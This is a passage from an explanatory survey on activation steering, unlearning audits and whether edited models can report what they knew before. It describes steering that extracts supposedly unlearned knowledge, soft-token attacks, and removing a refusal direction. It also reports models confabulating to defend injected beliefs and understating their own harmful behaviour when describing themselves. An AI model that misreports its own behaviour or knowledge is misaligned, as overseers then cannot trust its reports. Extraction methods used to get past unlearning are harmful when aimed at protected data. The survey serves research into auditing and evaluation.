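| The model computes from the edited value | Write in a false value, vary the next step, and check that each result follows from the false value |

One edit passed the hardest of these tests. The researchers had fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down its position after each one. The position included one bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the activation where the model had written this bit so that it represented the opposite value, but left the text unchanged. The model's next step then followed from the altered position 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

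This is good evidence that the model computes from the edited value, but the researchers supplied that value. Passing the hardest test therefore doesn't show that the information was in the model beforehand. If a steered model outputs 1948 and then correctly calculates that the WHO was 52 years old in 2000, it is using the year, but the year could have come from the steering vector.

Shih and colleagues then tested a more ordinary kind of steering. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new word. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. In half of the prompts they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish for "cat". They built a steering vector from the model's internal activity on 45 prompts with correct examples, then added it while the model processed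 64 new prompts with shuffled examples.

If the vector worked by recreating the model's natural state on a correct prompt, two other edits should also work. The first, called patching, copies the activation from the correct prompt into the same layer of the shuffled run. The second adds the vector after shrinking it to the size of the natural difference between the two activations. The table shows how much each edit favoured the right answer over an alternative, on a scale where patching the chosen layer and every later one scores 1. Patching all those layers made both models choose the right answer on all 64 prompts.

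| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, patched at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector, same length as the steering vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length as the steering vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither edit had much effect. At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it didn't recreate the natural activation at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer for each model because steering worked well there, and they patched only the last position in the prompt. The natural state might be spread over other positions or layers.

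Llama almost certainly had the Spanish translations in its weights before steering. The researchers built the vector without the test words, and the alternative answer was also a Spanish word, so a general push towards Spanish wouldn't have been enough to produce the right one. A vector can release knowledge by putting the model into a state it would never reach by itself, so showing that steered states are unnatural isn't strong evidence against this.

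The Qwen result is harder to interpret. A vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, perhaps because many different steering vectors weaken the influence of the misleading examples. The model could still have known the past tenses, but the past-tense vector's success was not evidence that that vector contained anything specific to the past tense.

### Steering a model after unlearning

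Unlearned models are a natural place to look for release, since people know what the original model could answer. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, built a vector for each question by comparing it with anonymised versions of itself. For "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?", they would replace Harry's name with other names. The vector was

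$$v = h_{\text{original}} - \bar{h}_{\text{anonymised}}$$

where $h_{\text{original}}$ is the unlearned model's activation at a chosen layer for the original question and $\bar{h}_{\text{anonymised}}$ is its average activation there for the anonymised versions. This is much like the subtraction that Peleg and colleagues used to look for leftover knowledge, except that here the researchers added the result back, at double strength, while the model generated the first token of its answer.

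They tried this on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, using 62 questions that the original model found easy. They sampled 2,000 answers to each question and scored each answer by how often its most common word appeared among the samples. If the model knows the subject, right answers should score higher than wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering.

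The researchers built the vectors using only the unlearned model's own activations, without the answers, so the vectors are very unlikely to have supplied the answers. Some of the gain could have come from making all Harry Potter names more likely. That would be weaker evidence about any particular fact, but the associations behind that effect must also have survived in the weights.

The method didn't work for narrower facts. For almost all of 40 questions about two of the invented TOFU authors, steering didn't make the right answer more common. Seyitoğlu and colleagues also tried steering on 20 facts that they had overwritten one at a time in GPT-2 XL. It moved the model away from the false replacement but didn't restore the original answer. For one actress's mother tongue, the right language was among the likelier tokens, but the researchers attribute this to her name, from which the language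 could be guessed.

Their explanation is that a model can connect Harry Potter to his best friend in many ways, through books, scripts and articles, but may have learned an invented author's birthplace from one sentence. This is plausible, though the three tests also used different models and unlearning methods. The TOFU facts may actually have been erased, since Deeb and Roger found that two ordinary unlearning methods left little sign of facts recently added by fine-tuning.

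However, failed steering isn't good evidence that a fact is missing. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 kinds of behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. Another model scored the answers out of 100 for how well they showed the intended trait. Steering did slightly better than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9). But steering scored only 51.4 on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, while prompting the same model scored 89.1.

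Llama therefore had what it needed to imitate these people, but steering failed to elicit it. Bas and Novak suggest that steering is poor at introducing specific knowledge that isn't already active in the context. Each of their vectors was also an average over 200 examples, which probably preserves a general manner much better than biographical detail. In Seyitoğlu and colleagues' method, by contrast, the question mentioned the subject and had its own vector. If an auditor steers an unlearned model towards "Marie Curie" and gets nothing useful, the sensible next step is to try a prompt.

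### Steering as a change in prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of the third reading, in which a vector shifts the probabilities. They treat examples in the prompt as evidence for a concept and steering as a change in how likely the concept was before any evidence. The concept might be a narcissistic persona, for instance. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, their formula is

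$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $b$ is the starting point with neither steering nor examples. The researchers estimate $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from the model's behaviour. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with what Llama 3.1 8B did.

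If an unsteered model gives the persona's answer 2% of the time, $b$ is about −3.9. A vector that adds 3.9 raises the rate to 50%, and one twice as strong raises it to 98%. As with the reward formula for reinforcement learning, a large change in behaviour may only be a multiplication of odds that were already there. Nobody can determine $b$, the value that describes the unsteered model, from the steered answer alone.

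The same arithmetic applies to a date. A model that has learned nothing about the WHO might give 1948 and 1949 equal probability as the organization's founding year. A vector that adds 3 to the log-odds of 1948 would make the model give that year 95% of the time, so it would look confident about a fact it had never learned.

The formula describes only average behaviour, deals with only two alternatives, and breaks down when steering is too strong. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering sometimes had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that a model doesn't represent the concept at all, in which case no amount of steering would help. Successful steering towards a narcissistic persona is therefore some evidence that the model represents how a narcissist would answer, but not that the unsteered model was already narcissistic.

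### Suppressing "deception" and claims of experience

The most contested inference from steering is about consciousness, which chatbots usually deny having. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that one model usually claimed to be conscious when they suppressed its features associated with deception and roleplay. If those features really control lying, the result seems to suggest that its usual denials are lies.

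Berg and colleagues first prompted seven commercial models to focus on their own focus, feed their output back into their input, and avoid abstract, third-person explanations. They then asked each model what, if anything, its direct subjective experience was. The models reported experience in 66–100% of trials. With three control prompts, including one about consciousness as a topic, six of the seven almost never did. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported it in every trial even when the researchers asked the question with no preparation.

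For the steering experiment, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features. Each feature has a label describing the text that tends to activate it, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they picked two to four deception or roleplay features and either suppressed or amplified them all. The answer was yes in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of the 50 with them amplified.

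Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims of experience were roleplay, amplifying roleplay should have made them more common. Taken at face value, they write, the result implies that the models may be roleplaying their denials. They offer three further pieces of evidence:

- Llama scored 0.44 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This suggests that the features affect honesty more generally.
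- The same steering had little effect on whether the model produced violent, sexual or other content that safety training discourages, so it didn't seem to switch that training off.
- After the control prompts, the model never claimed experience, whichever way they steered it.

They don't claim that any of this shows the model is conscious.

Much of the argument depends on whether the features are labelled correctly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic feature extraction and steering with Llama 3.1 but concluded that such results need major caution. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports that in a small Qwen model, suppressing the ten most common "deception" features made every deceptive response non-deceptive, as the label would suggest. But amplifying them also made half of the deceptive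 responses non-deceptive. If Llama's "deception" features behave similarly, a denial produced by amplifying them isn't necessarily a lie.

The TruthfulQA result is also ambiguous. The main text compares suppression with amplification but doesn't give the unsteered model's score, so the gap might come from amplification making the answers worse rather than suppression making the model more honest.

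The control prompts are weaker evidence than they appear. Going from 16% to 96% multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 126. Suppose that after a control prompt the amplified model would say yes once in 10,000 attempts. If suppression multiplied those odds by 126 too, the rate would rise to only about 1.2%, and a run of 50 trials would more likely than not contain no "yes". A general shift towards such claims could therefore look specific to the self-focus prompt. The same problem could leave an effect on violent or sexual content undetected if the model almost always refuses to produce it.

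Answering "yes" also always meant claiming consciousness, and Tan and colleagues found that models are often easier to steer towards "yes". Asking a reversed question, such as whether the model lacks consciousness, would help to check whether this bias affected the answers. Steering with the same number of random features would also help, but the main text doesn't report that comparison. The self-focus prompt may also have contributed to the claims of consciousness, because telling a model to avoid third-person explanations discourages it from describing itself as software.

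Berg and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that the model may be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay. In that case, suppressing roleplay features wouldn't stop the imitation. They also say that separating the effect of safety training from other effects would require access to base models. Šekrst's trace of OLMo 2 suggests why that access matters. Later training made denials more common, but the base model gave both kinds of answer, so neither was obviously the one that training had covered up.

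There appears to be no published direct replication of the feature-steering experiment. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, on three smaller Llama and Gemma models. In one intervention, they removed from the activations a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, found by comparing harmful with harmless instructions. In the other, they added a "consciousness vector", the average difference in activations between responses that affirmed the model's consciousness and responses that denied it. They then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, to what extent various things have minds.

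| Rated for having a mind | Unsteered | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

Steering with the consciousness vector is weak evidence of what the unsteered models believed about themselves. The researchers built the vector from the claims it was meant to produce, and chose its strength partly by how much it increased those claims. It also raised the ratings of everything except humans to roughly the human rating. If the 7.04 rating showed the models' hidden opinion of themselves, the other ratings would show that they also believed technology had a mind.

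Removing the refusal direction is more informative, because that direction came from requests rather than from claims about consciousness. Removing it more than doubled the models' rating of themselves, though the rating stayed below the middle of the scale. Weakening safety training can therefore strengthen such claims in these models, an explanation Berg and colleagues had argued against for their own models. But the ratings of technology and natural things rose too, so the increase could reflect a general willingness to attribute minds, or to agree. Kim and colleagues ran a placebo with physical properties such as durability, but they used it to study how training changes the directions inside the model, so it doesn't rule out a tendency to agree with the survey questions. They also say they haven't established whether the models' claims about themselves cause the other changes.

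Berg and colleagues' experiment therefore establishes fairly little about unsteered Llama. After the self-focus prompt, the model could produce either answer, and features labelled as deception and roleplay strongly influenced which one it gave. To show that the denial was a lie, Berg and colleagues would also need evidence that the model represented "I am conscious" as true while denying it. Even that would leave open whether the model was conscious, because it would be evidence only about how the model represented itself. Researchers who train a secret into a model can check the extracted answer against that secret, but here they have no known answer to check against.

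### Controls for a steering test

The cases above suggest the following checks. "Matched length" means that the comparison vector is as long as the steering vector, so both shift the model's activations by the same distance.

| Control | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of matched length | Whether any large disturbance would do the same | In Qwen, it had about a third of the past-tense vector's effect |
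| Vector for an unrelated concept, of matched length | Whether the effect is specific to the concept | In Llama it did almost nothing, but in Qwen it worked at least as well |
| Steering vector at natural size | Whether the effect needs an unnaturally large push | The effect almost disappeared in both models |
| Vector built without access to the answer | Whether the vector could have supplied the answer | The Harry Potter vectors pass, but the consciousness vector doesn't |
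| Unrelated and reversed questions | Whether steering makes "yes" more likely in general | *Introspection or entropy?* tests for the same shift on unrelated factual questions |

Some of these tests matter more than others for a claim about prior knowledge. The Llama translation vector failed at natural size, although the model clearly knew the words. But a vector that contains the answer can pass the tests with random and unrelated vectors without providing any evidence about what the model knew.

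For isolated facts, a tester could combine these controls with Deeb and Roger's method of splitting the questions. The tester would build one vector from the facts in T, add it to the unlearned model, and ask about the unrelated facts in V. If accuracy on V rises well above what random vectors of the same length achieve, the answers almost certainly came from the weights. A vector built from T can't have supplied them, and a push towards any one answer wouldn't explain the rise.

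## Can a model report what it knew or said before the change?

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, and someone asks it whether it knew this before fine-tuning. It may well answer yes, but it computes that answer with its current weights and has no access to the old ones. It has a record of its earlier state, such as a log of its old answers, only if someone put one in its prompt or training data.

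Steering can leave a record that lasts until the conversation ends. A model stores some of the values it computes for each token in a conversation and reuses them for later tokens. If a researcher steers the model during the first message and then stops, the values stored during that message still reflect the steering.

### When a report counts as evidence

Šekrst takes two conditions from the philosophy of testimony. The statement must be about the model that produces it (the reference condition), and the reported state must help cause the statement (the causation condition). Someone who tells us it is raining gives us evidence about the weather because the weather is one of the reasons they spoke, while a recording of the same sentence gives us none, even if it is raining. To test for causation, we ask whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the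 prompt the same. Šekrst's trace of OLMo 2 showed that the usual denials of feelings came from training, so she counts them as no better evidence than claims to have feelings.

Both conditions are harder to meet when the report is about an earlier version. When the changed model says "I already knew that", "I" has to refer to the original model, and the answer has to depend on whether that model knew the year. It could, since fine-tuning starts from the original weights. A researcher could test this with two original models, one that knew the year and one that didn't, by fine-tuning both on the same data until they answer 1948 and then asking each whether it had known beforehand. If both said yes equally often, their answers would be no evidence of what either original model knew. The experiments below test parts of this, though none varies what the original model knew.

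### Noticing an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested causation by changing the model's internal state. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added a steering vector for one of 50 words, built by the usual subtraction of activations.

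At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept vector and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. When Lindsey injected nothing, no production model reported an injection in 100 trials, which is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3%. Injecting the vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

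Some reports therefore depend on the model's internal state, but it is less clear which feature of that state. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open-weight models. Depending on the layer, one of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" 75% of the time.

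The same model also accepted some strange suggestions while steered. At a setting where detection worked well, it reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it does detect something. They think it detects that its processing is unusual and then guesses the content.

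An unusual prompt can also lead a model to report an injected thought. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with no steering, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when given "manipulation through the text" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from steering. If a model detects only that something is odd, its reports can't establish whether it was steered, let alone what it would have answered without steering.

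### Reporting on an earlier moment

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can report on its past. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the reply himself. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. When he went back and added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it.

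A vector for a different word had less effect, and adding the "bread" vector only after the reply didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations from before the word appeared, which meets the causation condition. But the answer was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word in every case. A report can thus depend on a model's earlier state and still be wrong about what the model did. Anyone who can edit the stored activations can also change the report.

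In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) asked a model about steering that had already stopped. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. Because the text of that exchange was fixed in advance and the steering had stopped, the only evidence of the injection was in the values the model had stored while processing the exchange. The table shows the average probability of "yes".

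| Prompt | No earlier injection | Earlier injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question with a document explaining how a model could detect this | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The model's intermediate layers carried a strong signal of the injection, but the last few layers mostly suppressed it. Without the document, the model's answers would have suggested that it had no trace of the injection. When the researchers gave the model a list of nine concepts, they could also identify some of the injected ones from its intermediate layers well above chance, but never "cats" or "bread".

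However, the model couldn't tell what kind of intervention it had undergone. In some trials, the prompt falsely described the intervention as fine-tuning the model's weights towards a concept. With the explanatory document, the model distinguished injection from no injection with 84% accuracy under this false description and 70% under the true one (chance is 50%). A model that agrees it has been fine-tuned may therefore be reacting to something else.

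Edited models can also be wrong about much more recent events. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) found that they misreported what the user had just asked them to do.

### Interventions also change the ability to report

Comparing a model's self-reports from before and after an intervention assumes that they are equally reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. The chat version made no false claims and detected some of the real injections. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published the intermediate versions, this ability was absent after supervised fine-tuning and first appeared after preference optimisation.

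Later changes can alter a model's reporting again. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from the chat version of Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. A model that starts to "admit" something after an intervention may therefore have changed only in how readily it reports. This is another reason to be cautious about the claims of consciousness that Llama made after its "deception" features were suppressed.

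The opposite mistake is to assume that a model lacks knowledge because it doesn't report it or reports it inaccurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, was buying a washing machine and gave fixed weights to features such as noise and price. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the model to state the weights and compared its answers with the weights implied by its own choices.

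| Correlation | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choices with the characters' true preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Model's stated weights with its own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model had learned most of the preferences by the first checkpoint, but someone relying on the stated weights would have concluded that it learned them between the two checkpoints. The models that reported accurately also tended to use the same parts of the network for choosing and for reporting, as we would expect from the causation condition. The reference condition is harder to apply here, because the questions were about what a character would prefer rather than about the model.

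### Training a model to report

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained this ability directly by fine-tuning seven models to notice and name injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections on concepts it had not seen in training, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time and raised no false alarms on clean inputs.

The skill was narrow, however. In a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, detection worked for vectors that pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, but fell to 1% for vectors built by principal component analysis, which pointed elsewhere. Gemma also lost much of its general ability, with its score on a set of school mathematics problems falling from 82.8% to 13.0%. Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it, and the trained versions were more easily steered into wrong answers. Training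 a model this way also changes it again, and teaches it to report new injections rather than what it knew or said before the earlier change.

For fine-tuning, the usual approach is to train an add-on. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes many copies of a model, each trained to have a different known behaviour, and trains a single LoRA adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method and points out an ambiguity in it. If $M$ is the original model, $\delta$ the change from fine-tuning, $A$ the adapter and $\oplus$ the operation of applying a change to the weights, then in its setting

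$$(M \oplus \delta) \oplus A = (M \oplus A) \oplus \delta.$$

The same network can be seen either as a fine-tuned model that has gained the ability to describe itself, or as a version of the original model trained as an interpreter and given another model's weight change to describe. The output is the same either way, so whether to call it a self-report is a matter of taste. It is probably safer to treat it as an instrument reading, which needs checking against models whose changes are already known.

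*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a changed model can compare itself with its original. The researchers took 213 fine-tuned versions of two models from Hugging Face, a public model library, and asked each whether it had become safer, riskier or neither on subjects such as weapons and fraud. They checked the answers by giving each original model and its fine-tuned versions the same harmful requests and comparing how often they complied.

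Without special training, the fine-tuned models gave the right direction 13–32% of the time, below the 33% expected from random guessing. They did much better with adapters trained to report such changes, but the improvement was smaller on unfamiliar cases. On new models and new subjects, the better of two adapters was right 56% of the time for one model family and 52% for the other. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48% and 51%. Training the adapters also required comparisons with the original models, so where nobody kept a copy of the original, the method can at best apply what researchers learned from models whose originals they had.

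### Descriptions that would fit any model

A self-description can sound personal and still fail the reference condition. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often each abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the models to predict these rates for different situations and calculated how well the predictions correlated with the actual behaviour.

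| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the same questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

The third and fourth rows matter most. Removing any mention of the model from the question didn't make the predictions worse, and other models' descriptions of themselves fitted the model at least as well as its own did. The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking about "you" did consistently make them understate harmful behaviour. Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

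Giving a model its own history slightly raised the correlation, from 0.04 to 0.19. But a separate model that read the same history reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the record, and the model had no advantage in reading it.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had trained on, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting. Each fine-tuned model was therefore partly reporting on the model it had been before. It could do this because the training data recorded the original model's behaviour, and an investigator who has that record can read it directly.

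### Using a report as a lead

A report can still be worth following up, and its error rates show by how much. Suppose that 1% of conversations contain an earlier injection, and that a model detects them at the rates that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found with the explanatory document. If it says yes, the probability of an injection is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.399}{0.01 \times 0.399 + 0.99 \times 0.008} \approx 0.34.$$

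A "yes" raises the probability from 1% to about 34%, which would justify a closer look, while a "no" lowers it only to about 0.6%. These figures hold only for that model and prompt. With Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A tester therefore needs to measure both of a model's error rates before giving its reports any weight.

The most useful reports are specific and easy to check. If a model reports that it was trained to avoid questions about the WHO, a tester knows what to ask next, but a report such as "I have always known that" gives the tester nothing new to test. Asking an unrelated model the same question also helps. If its account of itself is much the same, the first model's account is probably generic.

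A model's report about its earlier version should be checked against the same evidence as anyone else's. The original checkpoint can confirm what the model knew or how fine-tuning changed it, and a dated log can confirm what it said. Checking a claim about steering requires the researcher's log of the vectors and a second run without them. If none of this evidence is available, a model's statement that it already knew a fact is very weak evidence, since a model that learned the fact last week could easily produce the same sentence.

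## Who should have to prove the claim?

Suppose a company says its chatbot no longer knows a former patient's diagnosis. The patient doubts this but can only type questions into the chatbot, and the company has deleted the original weights. Neither can settle the matter, but a regulator still has to decide whether to accept the company's claim. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is too weak, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. In an English civil case, for example, the claimant usually has the burden, and the standard is that the claim must be more likely true than not.

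Arguments about AI models often confuse who must provide the evidence with how strong that evidence must be. Someone who says that "the developer should have to prove deletion" has said who must provide it, but not whether 51% confidence would be enough. The standard of proof can decide the dispute. No current test can show with certainty that a large language model lacks a fact, so a developer who had to prove deletion with certainty would always lose.

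### Three ways to assign the burden

The simplest rule is that whoever makes a claim has to prove it. This discourages careless claims, since accusing a developer takes a minute and answering the accusation may take weeks. But the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever speaks first. "The model has forgotten this" and "the model still knows this" are claims about the same weights, so each side can avoid the burden by waiting for the other to make its claim. An outsider who can't run the original model will also often be unable to prove a claim that is true.

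Another rule puts the burden of proof on the party with the weights and records, who can usually find the answer most easily. It also gives developers a reason to keep checkpoints and logs, which they may benefit from destroying if they never have to prove anything. But no developer can run every test critics propose, and disclosing records may expose personal data or dangerous weights. For open-weight models, everyone has the weights, so the rule matters mainly for the training data and earlier checkpoints.

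The burden could instead follow the cost of error. Let $c_F$ be the cost of accepting the claim if it is false, $c_R$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and $p$ the probability that it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_F$ and rejecting it has an expected cost of $p\,c_R$, so we should accept it only if

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_R}.$$

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and claims to have removed instructions for making a pathogen. If wrongly believing this claim would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly disbelieving it, the developer should have to make us 99% confident that it is true. An outsider who warns that the instructions are still there might need to show only a 1% chance that they are, because the outsider is disputing the same claim.

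This formula sets the standard of proof and assigns the burden only indirectly, since whoever needs to move us past the threshold has to find the evidence. Its weakness is that people may disagree about how harmful a mistake would be even more than they disagree about the model, and anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can demand almost any proof from others.

| Claim | If the claimant must prove it | If the party with the weights and records must | If the burden follows the cost of error |
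|---|---|---|---|
| A developer says it deleted some knowledge | Developer | Developer | Developer, when surviving knowledge could do serious harm |
| An outsider says a model has hidden knowledge | Outsider | Developer | Developer for dangerous knowledge, outsider for trivia |
| A researcher says steering revealed a belief | Researcher | Researcher, who has the vectors and the unsteered runs | Depends on what people would do if they accepted the claim |

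The rules mostly give the same answer for the developer and the researcher. For the outsider, a reasonable compromise is to split the work with the developer. The outsider should first produce a controlled result that makes the claim plausible, such as a recovery test that works much better on this model than on one known to lack the fact. The developer should then have to rerun the test on the old checkpoint or let an auditor do so. The amount of evidence needed at each stage depends on the possible harm.

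A steering researcher who calls something a belief has to defend a philosophical claim as well as an experimental one. The controls for a steering test can support the claim that the unsteered model encoded something, but the researcher would need a separate argument that the model believed it.

### Presence is easier to show than absence

One fair test that brings out a fact is enough to show that a model still holds it, but to show that the model lacks it, we would have to rule out every test that anyone might try. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, asked several families of multilingual models for the same unlearned information in different languages and scripts, and found that the amount of forgetting varied substantially. An auditor who tested only in English could have passed a model that would reveal the information in another language.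 *SMI* (2026) uses "illusory forgetting" for the mistake of concluding that a model has forgotten because an attack failed.

A test's failure to detect a fact is still evidence that the fact is gone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model kept a fact, and a test detects surviving facts half the time and never gives a false positive. One failure lowers the probability that the fact survived to 33%, and five independent failures lower it to about 3%. But if a fifth of surviving facts can't be detected by any test in the set, no number of failures can lower the probability below about 17%. Failures on five different kinds of test are therefore much stronger evidence than failures on fifty versions of one. They might be enough for a regulator who asks for 90% confidence, but not for one who asks for certainty.

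A single success proves that the model holds the knowledge only if the test didn't supply the answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) examines an attack that puts adjustable vectors into the prompt in place of ordinary tokens and optimises them until the model produces a target text. A strong enough auditor could use the attack to make a model produce any text, whether or not it had been in the training data and whichever unlearning method the developer had used. A few of these vectors could produce random strings more than 400 characters long. Each vector, like a steering vector, can hold more than enough information to encode such a string. An outsider who used this attack to extract the patient's diagnosis would have to show that it couldn't extract a false diagnosis just as easily.

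### Can an auditor tell from the weights?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a regulator can't avoid these difficulties by inspecting the unlearned weights and asking whether training without the deleted data could have produced them, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

Their argument starts from how training updates a model. At each step, the program takes a small batch of $b$ examples, calculates the change that each one calls for, and applies the average:

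$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i$$

where $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Only the average matters. If a model had one weight, a batch with gradients 2 and 4 would have exactly the same effect as a batch with gradients 1 and 5.

A dishonest company could exploit this by replacing every batch in its training log that contained the patient's record with a batch of other records that has nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues find such batches by sampling many at random and keeping the closest match. An auditor who repeats the logged steps will find small discrepancies, but has to tolerate some because different hardware gives slightly different results. The forged log shows a plausible way of reaching the existing weights without the patient's record, so the company can claim to have unlearned the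 record without changing the model.

They compare this to a Lego castle made of bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder can leave the castle intact and hand over an identical brick that another friend lent.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. A company has to show that its procedure can remove the data's effect and that it carried the procedure out, and it can't show either from the finished weights.

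This argument is strong when the question is whether a company used someone's data, but it applies much less to claims about what a model knows. If the same weights could have come from training with or without the patient's record, they encode the diagnosis in both cases or in neither. If a tester gets the diagnosis from the model with a fair prompt, the model knows it, regardless of what the log contains. A company could also delete the record, retrain honestly and still have a model that knows the diagnosis, because a newspaper had printed it.

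Another problem with comparing the unlearned model to a retrained one is that a test that looks for any difference will fail a developer who did everything right. The usual ideal, which Yu, He and colleagues (2025) examine in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, is behaviour identical to that of a retrained reference model. According to Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, methods that only adjust the current weights can't reach this ideal, because they leave some trace of the deleted data unless they retrace the original training. Even two models trained from scratch on the same data can differ, for instance because of different batch sizes.

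Ribero and her colleagues found this error when they ran standard two-sample tests on properly retrained models. Their alternative uses three sets of outputs to test whether a model is closer to a safely retrained model or to the original. Retrained models consistently passed. Among the approximate unlearning methods, only one that trains on random labels passed, while ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and a third method failed, though Ribero warns that these were simplified implementations.

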